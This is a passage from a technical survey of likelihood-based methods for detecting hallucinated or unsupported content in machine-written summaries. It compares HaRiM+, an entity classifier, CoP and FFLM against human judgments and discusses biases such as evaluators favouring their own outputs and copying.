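Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, measured the same bias in likelihood scores without a baseline. They had versions of BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, Flan-T5 and Cohere's model summarize 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, then scored all the summaries with 20 models from the same families. They rescaled each scorer's results from 0 to 1. The highest scores tended to occur when the scorer and summarizer were the same model. Better writing can't easily explain this pattern, since a better summarizer should have scored well with every scorer.

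The bias was stronger when the scorers compared summaries with the source than when they compared them with a human reference. It was strongest when the two models matched in size and training data. Shared training data affected scores even across model families. On CNN/DailyMail articles, T5 scorers trained on XSum gave higher scores to BART models trained on XSum than to T5 models without summarization training. Using a separate scoring model therefore offers limited protection against the bias if it was trained on the same data as the summarizer.

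Liu and colleagues recommend against scoring summaries with the model that wrote them. They had few human ratings for the systems they tested, so they could not say how much the bias reduces agreement with human judgments. They did not test HaRiM+, but its score includes the same log probability, and its default scoring model is a popular summarizer that users may well want to evaluate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes a similar bias in large language models that grade other models' output.

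As safeguards, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation only, or taking a majority vote among several models, excluding any related to the system under test.

### Copied and reworded summaries

HaRiM+ agreed with human judgment better on abstractive systems than on extractive ones. One likely reason is that extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, so most get near-perfect consistency ratings, with few differences for a detector to find. Another is that copied text is easy to predict, so HaRiM will often be close to zero even when a copied sentence is misleading out of context.

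Even when a detector does well on abstractive systems as a group, its scores may partly reflect how much the summaries copy from the source. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied two trained detectors, FactCC and DAE, on the SummEval summaries. DAE checks whether the source supports the grammatical relations between words in the summary. Both detectors' scores correlated more strongly with the average length of copied passages (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

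They then measured how often each detector ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did. Across all pairs, FactCC agreed with people 79 percent of the time, DAE 80 percent, and the length of copied passages alone 81 percent. Among systems that were both abstractive and highly faithful, all three fell to between 38 and 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. Much of the apparent skill had come from distinguishing between systems that copy a lot and weak systems that don't.

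Durmus and colleagues did not test likelihood scores, and their difficult group excluded the weak abstractive systems that any detector can spot. HaRiM+'s advantage on abstractive systems therefore doesn't show that it could rank good ones.

### A test case: pruned language models

These biases matter when researchers use HaRiM+ to compare models. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether pruning a model leads to more hallucination. Pruning removes some of a model's weights so that it needs less computing power to run. They removed half the weights from five language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using two pruning methods, and had the original and pruned versions summarize news, legal terms and medical abstracts.

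The results are ratios of the original model's score to the pruned model's, so a ratio below 1 means the pruned model scored better. For HaRiM+, the ratios ran from 0.69 to 1.00. Pruning seemed to reduce hallucination, since the pruned models also scored better in almost every comparison on two versions of SummaC, which uses a textual entailment model to compare summary sentences with source sentences.

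The size of the HaRiM+ ratios means little because it depends on the constant 7 that the code adds to each score, so only the direction of the difference between scores is informative. If the original model scores 3.0 and the pruned one 3.5, the ratio of original to pruned is 0.86. Without the constant, the scores are −4.0 and −3.5, and the ratio is 1.14, which would seem to favor the original.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of a model's stored knowledge and makes it rely more on the source. The pruned models' summaries shared more words with the source, and the more they shared, the lower the measured risk. But greater overlap could also raise HaRiM+ scores without any gain in faithfulness. Three of the five test collections came from CNN/DailyMail. If the scoring model was the default BART, it had been trained on summaries that copy heavily, and a pruned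 model that copies more would write text to which BART assigns higher probability. The summaries would also be more extractive, and HaRiM+ agrees less well with human judgments on extractive summaries.

Human judgments support part of the finding. Annotators compared summaries of 100 news articles by the original and pruned versions of two models. For Llama-2 7B, they found more hallucination in the original model's summary in 31 cases and in the pruned model's in 14. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 12 and 10, too close to show a difference. The pruned models left out important information more often than the originals, in 18 cases against 5 for Llama-2 and 13 against 9 for Mistral.

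HaRiM+ did not show the difference between the two models. Its average ratio for the same pruning method was 0.94 for both across the three news collections the articles came from. The version of SummaC with a trained final layer gave 0.62 for Llama-2 and 0.79 for Mistral, in line with the annotators. This is a small test, with only two models, but it favors the authors' own advice to use HaRiM+ together with SummaC.

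## Named entities: telling unsupported from false

HaRiM+ combines the conditional and unconditional probabilities in a fixed formula. Cao and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labeled examples to learn which combinations of the two point to an error. They scored only named entities (people, places, organizations, dates and numbers). They also separated whether the source supports an entity from whether the entity is true, a distinction the other scores don't make.

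Their main example is a BART summary of an article about asylum quotas in the European Union. The article mentions a "Mr Juncker" who spoke to the European Parliament, and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name, so both are hallucinations, but both were correct at the time. These details may well make the summary clearer to a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

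### Filling in a hidden entity

To get the unconditional probability, Cao and colleagues hide the entity and let a masked language model, a model trained to fill gaps in text, predict it from the rest of the summary. To get the conditional probability, they do the same with a second model that also receives the article. Write e₁ … eₙ for the tokens of the entity, c for the rest of the summary and x for the source:

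unconditional probability = p(e₁ | c) × p(e₂ | e₁, c) × … × p(eₙ | e₁ … eₙ₋₁, c)

conditional probability = p(e₁ | c, x) × p(e₂ | e₁, c, x) × … × p(eₙ | e₁ … eₙ₋₁, c, x)

These are products rather than averages, so long names get lower values.

The scores in earlier sections use only the words before a token, while these models also use the words after it. Almost anything could start a summary, but the later words in "___ has set out his proposals in a speech to MEPs" make it almost certain that the gap refers to a politician. This extra context raised AUROC slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91, when Cao and colleagues used the conditional probability alone to separate true entities from false ones. The unconditional probability alone reached only 0.62.

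The unconditional model is BART as released, and the source-aware model is BART trained further on XSum. For each training pair, Cao and colleagues hid one random entity in the journalist's summary and trained the model to write the complete summary. The two models differ in their training as well as their input, so the gap between their probabilities reflects both.

Two k-nearest-neighbors classifiers label each entity. One predicts whether the entity is supported, and the other predicts whether it is true. Each labeled entity is a point with three coordinates: its unconditional probability, its conditional probability, and a 1 or 0 for whether it appears in the article. For a new entity, each classifier finds the 30 closest labeled points and takes their most common label.

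With straight-line distance, the overlap coordinate strongly affects which entities are close together. Two entities that differ in overlap are at least as far apart as two that differ only in one probability, with values of 0 and 1. In effect, the classifier compares entities from the article with each other, and entities missing from the article with each other.

### The labeled entities

Cao and colleagues took 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and labeled the 2,838 entities in them:

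| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Tian Tian", a panda that the article names |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", for a park that the article names without its city |
| Unsupported and not true | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley cafe", for a siege at the Lindt cafe in Sydney |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea Bay Power Station", where Swansea was only the victim's home |

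Five annotators judged each property of an entity separately, so "Juncker" counts as supported and "Jean-Claude" does not. They looked up unsupported entities on Wikipedia and Google. If they found nothing to confirm or refute an entity, they labeled it not true, so the third group contains unverifiable details as well as false ones. The annotators' agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

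About half of the unsupported entities were true (441 of 862). Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but they judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary count as wrong. Their summarizers were also older than BART.

True and false additions tend to be different kinds of entity. Dates and numbers made up 45 percent of the false additions and 13 percent of the true ones. A model can learn a politician's first name from other articles because it is the same in all of them, whereas the date of an accident or the number of people hurt is specific to one event.

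Cao and colleagues discarded the 55 intrinsic errors before their experiments, so the results that follow apply only to additions. Intrinsic errors are a small share of all entities but more than a tenth of the wrong ones. They are also the hardest type for these methods to detect, because they often use a name that does appear in the source.

### Filippova's rule on summaries

The same experiments include the most direct test of Filippova's rule on summaries. Cao and colleagues kept her requirement that the unconditional probability be higher than the conditional one, but dropped her comparison with the model's top prediction and required instead that the entity be absent from the article. They compared this modified rule with plain word overlap, which flags every entity that is absent from the article.

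The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged entities that are errors) and recall (the share of errors the method flags). Each figure is the average of the F1 for errors and the F1 for correct entities. For "Unsupported", an error is any entity the article doesn't support, while for "False", it is an unsupported entity that is also untrue.

| Method | Unsupported | False |
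|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 91.7 | 74.2 |
| Filippova's rule, adapted | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| Full classifier | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Without the unconditional probability | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Without the conditional probability | 91.1 | 70.3 |
| Without word overlap | 74.8 | 77.2 |

The adapted rule did far worse than word overlap on both tasks, partly because of how the rule was changed. The new version can flag only entities that word overlap also flags, and it dropped most of those flags. Judging by its accuracy of 74.2 percent, it caught only about one in six of the unsupported entities.

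On the second task, word overlap wrongly flags every addition that is true, so dropping flags could have helped. But the rule also dropped most of the flags on false additions. Its accuracy of 84.5 percent is about what a detector would get by calling every entity true.

The result is therefore strong evidence against requiring the unconditional probability to be higher. It is weaker evidence about Filippova's original method, which compared two models trained on the same sentences and scored text written by people. It also doesn't cover scores that use the size of the gap.

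The full classifier, which runs two language models, is clearly best at finding false entities. At finding unsupported ones, it only matches word overlap, which searches the article for the name. The two methods have identical accuracy and F1 on this task, which suggests that the classifier follows the overlap coordinate. An earlier version of the paper, with 20 neighbors instead of 30, gave the classifier a slightly higher F1 of 91.9.

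### Low with the source and low without it

Cao and colleagues assumed that the source adds little evidence for a false entity, so the entity's probabilities with and without the source should be close. Their data fit this assumption. In a plot of one probability against the other, false entities cluster near zero on both axes. Their probability given the source averages 0.13, compared with 0.60 for unsupported but true entities and 0.76 for supported ones.

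A small gap between the two probabilities isn't enough to identify a false entity, because names that are easy to predict without the source also have a small gap. A classifier given the two values separately can distinguish these cases, because both probabilities are low for false names and high for predictable ones.

The conditional probability alone can also distinguish unsupported entities from false ones, and it contributes most to the classifier's performance. Without it, F1 for false entities falls from 81.8 to 70.3, which is lower than word overlap achieves without any model. Removing the unconditional probability lowers F1 by only 1.7 points. The test set contains roughly 125 false entities, so a handful of them could account for that difference, and Cao and colleagues report no significance test for it. The unconditional probability therefore added little or nothing in this experiment.

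When the classifier had to choose among all three labels, it found 56 percent of the false entities, and 71 percent of the entities it labeled false were false. Its "unsupported but true" label was correct only 61 percent of the time, so an editor who used it to decide which additions to keep would still have to look them up.

The classifier also did better than word overlap on the XSumFaith annotations, which Cao and colleagues converted into entity labels. Its F1 for false entities was 60.2, compared with 54.7 for word overlap and 48.0 for the adapted rule. The converted labels are noisy because the original annotators often marked a whole summary as hallucinated.

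Each summary's score came from the entity that the classifier was least confident was true, so one false name couldn't be offset by averaging it with correct ones. On the XSum part of QAGS, these scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.268 with human judgments, slightly above CoCo's best result of 0.241. On the XSum part of FRANK, the partial correlation was 0.183, compared with 0.155 for ROUGE-1.

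### What the scoring model learns from XSum

Unsupported but true entities have a high conditional probability even though the article doesn't contain them, so the scoring model must have learned them in training. To find out which data it learned them from, Cao and colleagues compared this model, trained on XSum, with another source-aware model they trained on CNN/DailyMail. Both models gave supported entities similar probabilities. The XSum model also gave many of the unsupported but true entities a high probability, while the CNN/DailyMail model gave them a very low one.

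They then searched both training sets for the ten articles most similar to each source. They looked at true additions to which the XSum model assigned at least about 150 times the probability that the CNN/DailyMail model did (a log ratio of at least 5). These entities appeared 2.19 times on average in the similar XSum examples and 0.77 times in those from CNN/DailyMail. For additions to which the XSum model assigned no more probability than the other model did, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46.

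XSum teaches models to add names that the article lacks, because its human-written summaries often do the same. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9 percent of the places named in these summaries do not appear in the article. In one example, the article reports a fire at Plasgran in Wimblington, and the journalist's summary places it in Cambridgeshire. A model trained on this pair learns to produce "Cambridgeshire" even though the article never mentions the county.

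Some of this knowledge is systematic. Dong, Wieting and Verga found 31.6 percent of the missing places by looking up the article's entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and following one link from each. Following two or three links added almost nothing. For the remaining places, a model in training has to draw on some other association or guess. Guesses can be wrong, as when a summarizer in the same study placed the Wimblington fire in Oxfordshire.

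The scoring model's training data therefore changes what a detector measures. A high conditional probability is partly a sign that an entity is true if the model was trained on XSum, but closer to a sign that the article supports the entity if it was trained on CNN/DailyMail. NCSOFT's advice against scoring models trained on XSum makes sense for a faithfulness metric, but a factuality classifier benefits from that training. How much it benefits is unclear, because Cao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for a classifier that uses the CNN/DailyMail model.

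Knowledge from training also goes out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, but a model trained on older news would probably still assign a high probability to "European Commission President" before his name in a summary of a later article.

The same noise affects summarizers. Cao and colleagues split the XSum training set into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 pairs whose summary names something that the article lacks, then trained BART on different mixtures. As the number of noisy pairs increased, ROUGE scores rose, but the share of entities that the classifier labeled true fell. A developer who optimizes only for ROUGE could therefore make summaries less factual without noticing.

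This experiment also made it possible to check the classifier without annotators. Of the entities absent from the article, 50.5 percent of those the classifier labeled true appeared in the journalist's own summary, compared with 12.7 percent of those it labeled false.

### The classifier as a training reward

Cao and colleagues also used the classifier to train a summarizer on noisy data. They used it to label every entity in the XSum training summaries, then penalized the summarizer for reproducing those labeled false. The share of entities in new summaries that the classifier labeled true rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent, while ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 45.1 to 44.6. Other metrics are a fairer test because the classifier had also supplied the reward. FEQA rose from 25.9 to 26.5 and DAE from 34.6 to 37.3. When the adapted version of Filippova's rule supplied the labels instead, both fell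 below their starting values, to 24.2 and 31.3. FEQA and DAE agree poorly with human judgments on XSum, so the gains are weak evidence.

### Is a true addition an error?

Like Maynez and colleagues, Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can improve a summary by giving readers background they need. Dong, Wieting and Verga go further and describe such added entities as a normal part of how people write summaries, and one that a model should learn to get right.

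In one test, a second model with access to Wikidata facts replaced entities in finished XSum summaries. For places absent from the article, agreement with the journalist's summary rose from 68.7 to 73.4 percent. The score from FactCC, which compares the summary with the article, fell from 22.8 to 21.3. A faithfulness detector can thus penalize a correction that makes a summary more accurate.

The opposing view is that a summary should report what its source contains, including the mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give the example of a student essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese without noting the change is true, but a teacher who reads it won't learn that the student got this wrong. They argue that such corrections are especially harmful in law, medicine and scientific research, where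 errors in the original can matter as evidence.

Researchers replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with plausible wrong ones, then had language models summarize the altered texts to measure how often the original entities reappeared. GPT-4o restored the original entity in just over 5 percent of cases, about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 11.8 percent for entities in the first quarter of a text and 1.0 percent for those in the last quarter. Telling the models to use only the given text cut the rate roughly in half.

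These corrections contradict the source, but Juncker's title does not, so the argument is weaker for harmless background. A news reader and a lawyer also want different things from a summary. But even a reader who welcomes background needs it to be true, and current detectors can't guarantee that. About as many of BART's additions were true as false, and both kinds look equally plausible. Until a detector can reliably tell them apart, it seems safer to flag both by default and let the user decide.

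Some newer test sets label true additions separately. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "benign" hallucinations, which world knowledge or common sense supports, from "unwanted" ones, and labels disputed cases "questionable". Model rankings can change with the labels counted. Among ten language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when all three labels did. For 21 percent of its summaries, the worst label was "benign". The test set consists of summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use.

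Annotators find the middle labels hard to apply. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and "benign" counted as consistent. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition. Its "Out-Dependent" label applies if a sentence follows from the document together with outside knowledge but not from the document alone, and annotators had to cite a web page that supplies the missing fact. For example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans would probably call this a paraphrase, because they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

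Of the 2,044 sentences that Ding and colleagues labeled, about 9 percent were Out-Dependent and another 15 percent were unfaithful. For GPT-5, the unfaithful share was about 6 percent. When they had large language models classify the sentences, the models missed most of the Out-Dependent ones and usually called them faithful. As with the scoring model trained on XSum, the likely reason is that a model which learned the missing fact in training can treat it as if the document had supplied it.

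*HALoGEN* (2025) counts any unfaithful statement in a summary as a hallucination, even if it is factually correct. It also reports that the vast majority of hallucinations in large language models' summaries introduce no outside facts. Most are errors in handling the document's own content, the type that Cao and colleagues removed from their data.

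## Adding the summary to the input instead of removing the source

The detectors described so far remove the source and measure how much less likely the summary becomes. CoP, short for "controlling the preference", instead keeps the source, adds a copy of the summary to the input, and measures how much more likely each token becomes. She et al. reasoned that a supported token gains little because the source already makes it likely, while an unsupported token gains a lot because the model could hardly have predicted it without the copy.

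### Scoring each token twice

Both passes use forced decoding. In the first, the summarizer receives the source x. In the second, it receives the source and the complete summary y. The score of token number t is:

CoP score = log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, y) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

A high score suggests hallucination, whereas with the log ratio a low value does. Averaging the score over all tokens gives a score for the whole summary.

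Take the report on the fire at Mina Kaur's bakery again, with invented numbers. The fire was on Tuesday, and a summarizer gives the correct "Tuesday" a probability of 0.70 from the source alone and 0.95 once it also has the summary. The score is log(0.95 / 0.70), or 0.31. Another summary says "Monday", which goes from 0.02 to 0.60 and scores 3.40. Other tokens might look like this:

| Token | Source only | Source and summary | CoP score |
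|---|---|---|---|
| "a" (harmless article) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| "Tuesday" (correct day) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| "Kaur" (in the false claim that the fire injured her) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| "blaze" (correct synonym for "fire") | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| "Monday" (wrong day) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| "Hollis" (invented surname) | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 7.82 |

The log ratio made "Kaur" look like the best-supported word, because the source raises its probability a thousandfold. CoP ignores that increase, so "Kaur" now looks slightly more suspicious than "Tuesday". But a correct use of her name with the same two probabilities would get the same score, and the harmless "blaze" scores not far below the wrong weekday.

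The method needs a model that copies text from its input whether or not the source supports it, which transformers do readily. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it, even in sequences of random tokens. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that the effect grows with each repetition. For two adjacent tokens, several repetitions raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4. One copy of the summary may therefore leave many probabilities well below 1.

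Adding the summary to the input avoids both of She and colleagues' objections to masking, because nobody has to choose which words to hide and the added text is fluent. But an article with its own summary attached is also an unusual input, and they did not measure whether it disturbs a summarizer less than mask symbols do. Their evidence is the pair of examples about the missing man and Uganda, which CoCo ranked in the wrong order. CoP ranks them correctly, giving the consistent summary −2.28 and the inconsistent one −4.12 when the sign is reversed so that higher is better.

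### Finding unsupported tokens in XSum summaries

The XSumFaith annotations mark the unsupported spans in 2,000 machine summaries, so they can test a detector token by token. She and colleagues used a BART summarizer trained on CNN/DailyMail. They set the threshold by the share of tokens to flag, so a user needs a rough idea of how common errors are. These are the F1 scores over all the tokens:

| Method | Labeled data used for training | F1 |
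|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | none | 59.3 |
| Cao and colleagues' classifier | labeled entities | 60.2 |
| CoP | none | 63.7 |
| DAE | about 2,000 examples | 65.0 |
| CoP with prompt tuning | 300 summaries | 66.6 |
| CoP with prompt tuning | 1,200 summaries | 69.6 |

CoP uses no labels, yet it comes within about a point of DAE, a trained checker. The comparison with the entity classifier is less informative because that classifier checks only names, dates and numbers, so it can't flag an unsupported verb.

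CoP and BARTScore both did worst on the newest of the four summarizers, which was built on the language model BERT. CoP's F1 there was 58.6 and BARTScore's was 51.8. On the older three, CoP's F1 was between 63.1 and 68.6.

Prompt tuning adds a short sequence of trainable vectors to the input and leaves BART's weights unchanged. In the first pass the vectors are next to each other, and in the second they are on both sides of the inserted summary. Training raises the CoP scores of unsupported tokens and lowers those of supported tokens. It changes only about 80,000 parameters, or 0.02 percent of the model. The gain of almost 6 points is large for so few trained parameters, but the detector was trained and tested on summaries from the same four summarizers and the same collection, so it could perform worse on other systems' summaries.

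### How close CoP is to a plain likelihood

If the summarizer copied perfectly, every token would have a probability of 1 in the second pass, so its logarithm would be zero. The CoP score would then be −log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), and its average would be BARTScore with the sign reversed. CoP can therefore improve on BARTScore only where copying is imperfect. Some tokens stay hard to predict even with the summary in the input, perhaps because several other sentences could begin at that point. BARTScore penalizes these tokens in full, while CoP subtracts part of the penalty.

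The Pearson correlations with human judgments fit this account:

| Score | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | FRANK, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
| CoCo | 0.588 | – | 0.241 | – |
| CoP | 0.730 | 0.561 | 0.266 | 0.228 |

CoP and BARTScore perform nearly the same on CNN/DailyMail, but CoP is ahead by 0.04 and 0.05 on XSum. The QAGS set is too small to show whether a difference of that size is real, so the gain on FRANK, which has about 1,000 summaries, is the better evidence.

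CoP's large lead over CoCo on CNN/DailyMail nearly disappeared in a later comparison. When Jia and colleagues ran CoCo themselves, also with BART, it scored 0.717 with sentence masking on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. On SummEval, it scored 0.394 with the same masking, compared with 0.236 for CoP. The ranking of the four masks also changed on the XSum part of QAGS, where sentence masking went from best to worst (0.165) and masking a short span was now best (0.253).

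The clearest evidence that CoP's second pass helps comes from tests with other scoring models. On the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, She and colleagues replaced BART with T5, another encoder-decoder model, and the correlation was 0.438 for the plain likelihood and 0.693 for CoP. With BRIO, a summarizer trained to rank candidate summaries, the correlations were 0.560 and 0.660. When a model's raw probabilities are a poor measure of consistency, comparing two of them seems to remove much of the distortion.

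### FFLM: three comparisons in one score

CoP, CoCo and HaRiM+ were all designed for models with training in summarization. Jia and colleagues asked whether a general language model would also work, and built FFLM on LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained only to predict text. They place "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") between the context and the text to be scored. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) had used the same marker in *GPTScore* to compute plain likelihoods with 19 language models.

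The dispute over empty inputs also doesn't apply to a general language model, because it has no encoder built to take a document. To get the unconditional probability, one starts the text with the summary, which is an ordinary input for such a model.

FFLM has three parts. Leaving out the earlier tokens to keep the formulas short, and writing m for the number of tokens in the summary and n for the number in the source, they are:

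A, the summary's gain from the source = (1/m) × Σ e^p(yₜ | x) × [log p(yₜ | x) − log p(yₜ)]

B, the source's gain from the summary = (1/n) × Σ e^p(xₜ | y) × [log p(xₜ | y) − log p(xₜ)]

C, CoP's term = (1/m) × Σ e^p(yₜ | x) × [log p(yₜ | x) − log p(yₜ | x, y)]

FFLM = 0.25 × A + 0.25 × B + 0.5 × C

Part C has the opposite sign to CoP, so that a high value always indicates a faithful summary. Without its weights, part A is the average log ratio, which *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) still uses to score faithful and unfaithful summaries at successive stages of a model's training. Jia and colleagues chose the coefficients 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 without fitting them to data. They gave A and B half the total weight between them because both compare a text with its unconditional probability.

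Jia and colleagues intended the factor e^p, like the logarithm, to emphasize unlikely tokens, but it gives more weight to likely ones. Even so, removing it lowered the Pearson correlation on all five rating sets, but by at most 0.04.

Adding part A also makes the false use of "Kaur" score higher than the correct "Tuesday" again. With the invented bakery numbers, parts A and C together give 0.25 × 3.24 − 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.50 for "Tuesday" and −2.27 for "Monday". They give 0.25 × 9.33 − 0.5 × 1.48 = 1.59 for "Kaur", more than three times the value for "Tuesday". CoP alone had correctly ranked "Tuesday" above "Kaur".

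### Why the first two parts disagree

Without weights and averaging, Bayes' rule would make parts A and B equal, yet in practice they correlate only weakly.

Averaging alone can make the two scores rank summaries differently. Suppose that, for a 600-token article, the log ratios sum to 60 for a 20-token summary and 90 for a 60-token summary, which contains more information about the article. Dividing by summary length gives 3.0 and 1.5, so the short summary scores higher. Dividing by article length gives 0.10 and 0.15, so the long one scores higher. The weights e^p also change the two sums differently, because they depend on the probabilities of different tokens.

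A deeper reason is that the two parts do not concern the same text. For the identity to hold, the model would have to satisfy:

p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The left side is the model's probability for an article followed by "TL;DR" and a summary. The right side is its probability for a summary followed by "TL;DR" and an article. The first order is common on the internet and the second is strange, so even an excellent model of internet text need not give them equal probabilities.

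The direction of prediction matters much less when the text is the same. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that the exact probability of a text does not depend on the order in which one predicts its tokens. They then trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The perplexities (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of the forward and backward models correlated above 0.99, although the forward models did slightly better. For the scrambled-order models, the correlation with the forward models was between 0.89 and 0.96.

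Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran a test closer to FFLM's situation. In one example, the text says that the speaker prefers reading "social observers" and then names a favorite author. They measured how much the stated preference shifted a model's odds between Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They then measured how likely the model found the same preference when it came after each name, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how large the shift should have been. Across ten models of up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation between observed and expected shifts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. Larger models generally did better, but every model shifted too little. The slope of observed against expected shifts ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where exact agreement would give 1.

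These were single sentences. For a whole article, part B is a small difference between two very large sums, so modest errors in predicting the article could be larger than part B. The mismatch has one benefit, because two exact duplicates would have added nothing to each other.

### FFLM against the ChatGPT of 2023

Jia and colleagues compared FFLM with ChatGPT, which they prompted with the article and the summary to classify whether the two were consistent. The table shows balanced accuracy on the six parts of SummaC. The last column shows results for SummaC-Conv, a detector by Laban and colleagues that adds a trained layer to an entailment model.

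| Test set | FFLM | CoP with LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT (2023) | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 71.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| SummEval | 84.4 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 83.9 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Polytope | 61.5 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 77.3 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 89.5 |
| XSumFaith | 58.9 | 54.1 | 64.7 | 66.4 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps FFLM's figures for SummEval and FRANK.)

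FFLM beat ChatGPT on five of the six sets but lost on XSumFaith, where the summaries reword the most. The comparison favored FFLM because Jia and colleagues used validation data from each set to choose FFLM's threshold and the weights of its three parts, whereas ChatGPT only answered a question. SummaC-Conv has the highest average of the three (74.4, against 73.0 for FFLM and 69.5 for ChatGPT), but its lead over FFLM comes entirely from FactCC, whose examples resemble the synthetic data SummaC-Conv was trained on.

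In rating summaries, FFLM with the fixed weights had a Pearson correlation of 0.563 on SummEval, compared with 0.49 for ChatGPT. On the XSum part of FRANK, ChatGPT scored higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.270 for FFLM.

FFLM's scores from LLaMA 7B, a small model, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.72 with human ratings. When Jia and colleagues asked the same model to grade the summaries directly, the correlations were below 0.1 on every set. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, did not exceed 0.19. The small model's probabilities evidently contained information about consistency that was missing from its grades.

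Newer models can answer when asked directly whether a document supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 test sets that also cover question answering and other tasks. The top systems all use models this way, and the best two average about 79.5 percent balanced accuracy. One of the two is Hobbs and Hinson's own system, a company product that combines three such models. These figures aren't comparable with those for SummaC, but news summaries clearly remain difficult. On the CNN/DailyMail part, the six systems with the highest published averages score only between 63.9 and 67.8.

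### Does a larger scoring model help?

Jia and colleagues also ran FFLM using models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Correlations with human ratings rose on all five sets from 3 to 7 billion, but the 13-billion-parameter model did not consistently beat the 7-billion one. They suggest that larger models memorize more of the biases in their training text. The 3-billion-parameter model was OpenLLaMA, another group's reproduction of LLaMA with different training data, so the gain from 3 to 7 billion may not be due to size alone.

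The kind of model made a bigger difference than its size. When LLaMA replaced BART in CoP, the correlation on SummEval rose from 0.236 to 0.551, but on the XSum part of QAGS it fell from 0.266 to 0.190. The system-level correlation on SummEval rose from 0.199 to 0.883. Jia and colleagues explain that BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail, is biased toward abstractive systems, although the extractive ones are more faithful. LLaMA lacks this bias. But a scorer that rewarded copying would also rank these 16 systems well, so the increase doesn't show that LLaMA is better at detecting errors.

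Training a model to follow instructions brought no clear benefit. When FFLM used Vicuna or Alpaca, two such versions of LLaMA, its correlations stayed within about 0.01 of those with the original LLaMA on four datasets and fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the XSum part of QAGS. Fu and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model tuned on human feedback gave worse likelihood scores than an earlier model of the same size in most of their tests.

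The scorer's strength relative to the summarizer may matter more than its absolute size. *Chainpoll* (2023), a company paper that introduces a rival detector, attributes the success of plain likelihood scores on SummEval to the scoring model being much stronger than the weak older systems that wrote the summaries. The advantage disappeared when a strong model did both the writing and the scoring. On two sets of answers meant to be based on given documents, GPTScore's AUROC averaged 0.558, barely above chance. The paper did not test CoP or FFLM, but LLaMA 7B was also much stronger than the systems in SummEval, where FFLM had its highest balanced accuracy.

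## Which errors are caught, and whether the subtraction helps

FRANK's annotators also labeled the type of each error, so researchers can test a score on each type separately. This is useful because a correlation over the whole test set doesn't show which errors a detector finds. Other experiments compare the scores with the plain conditional probability to see whether subtracting a baseline helps.

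### Three groups of errors

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate their error types with a short text about vaccines. In the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce it, scientists sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then completed successful trials. A COVID-19 vaccine is described in the text as unlikely to be ready "this year", although trials have begun.

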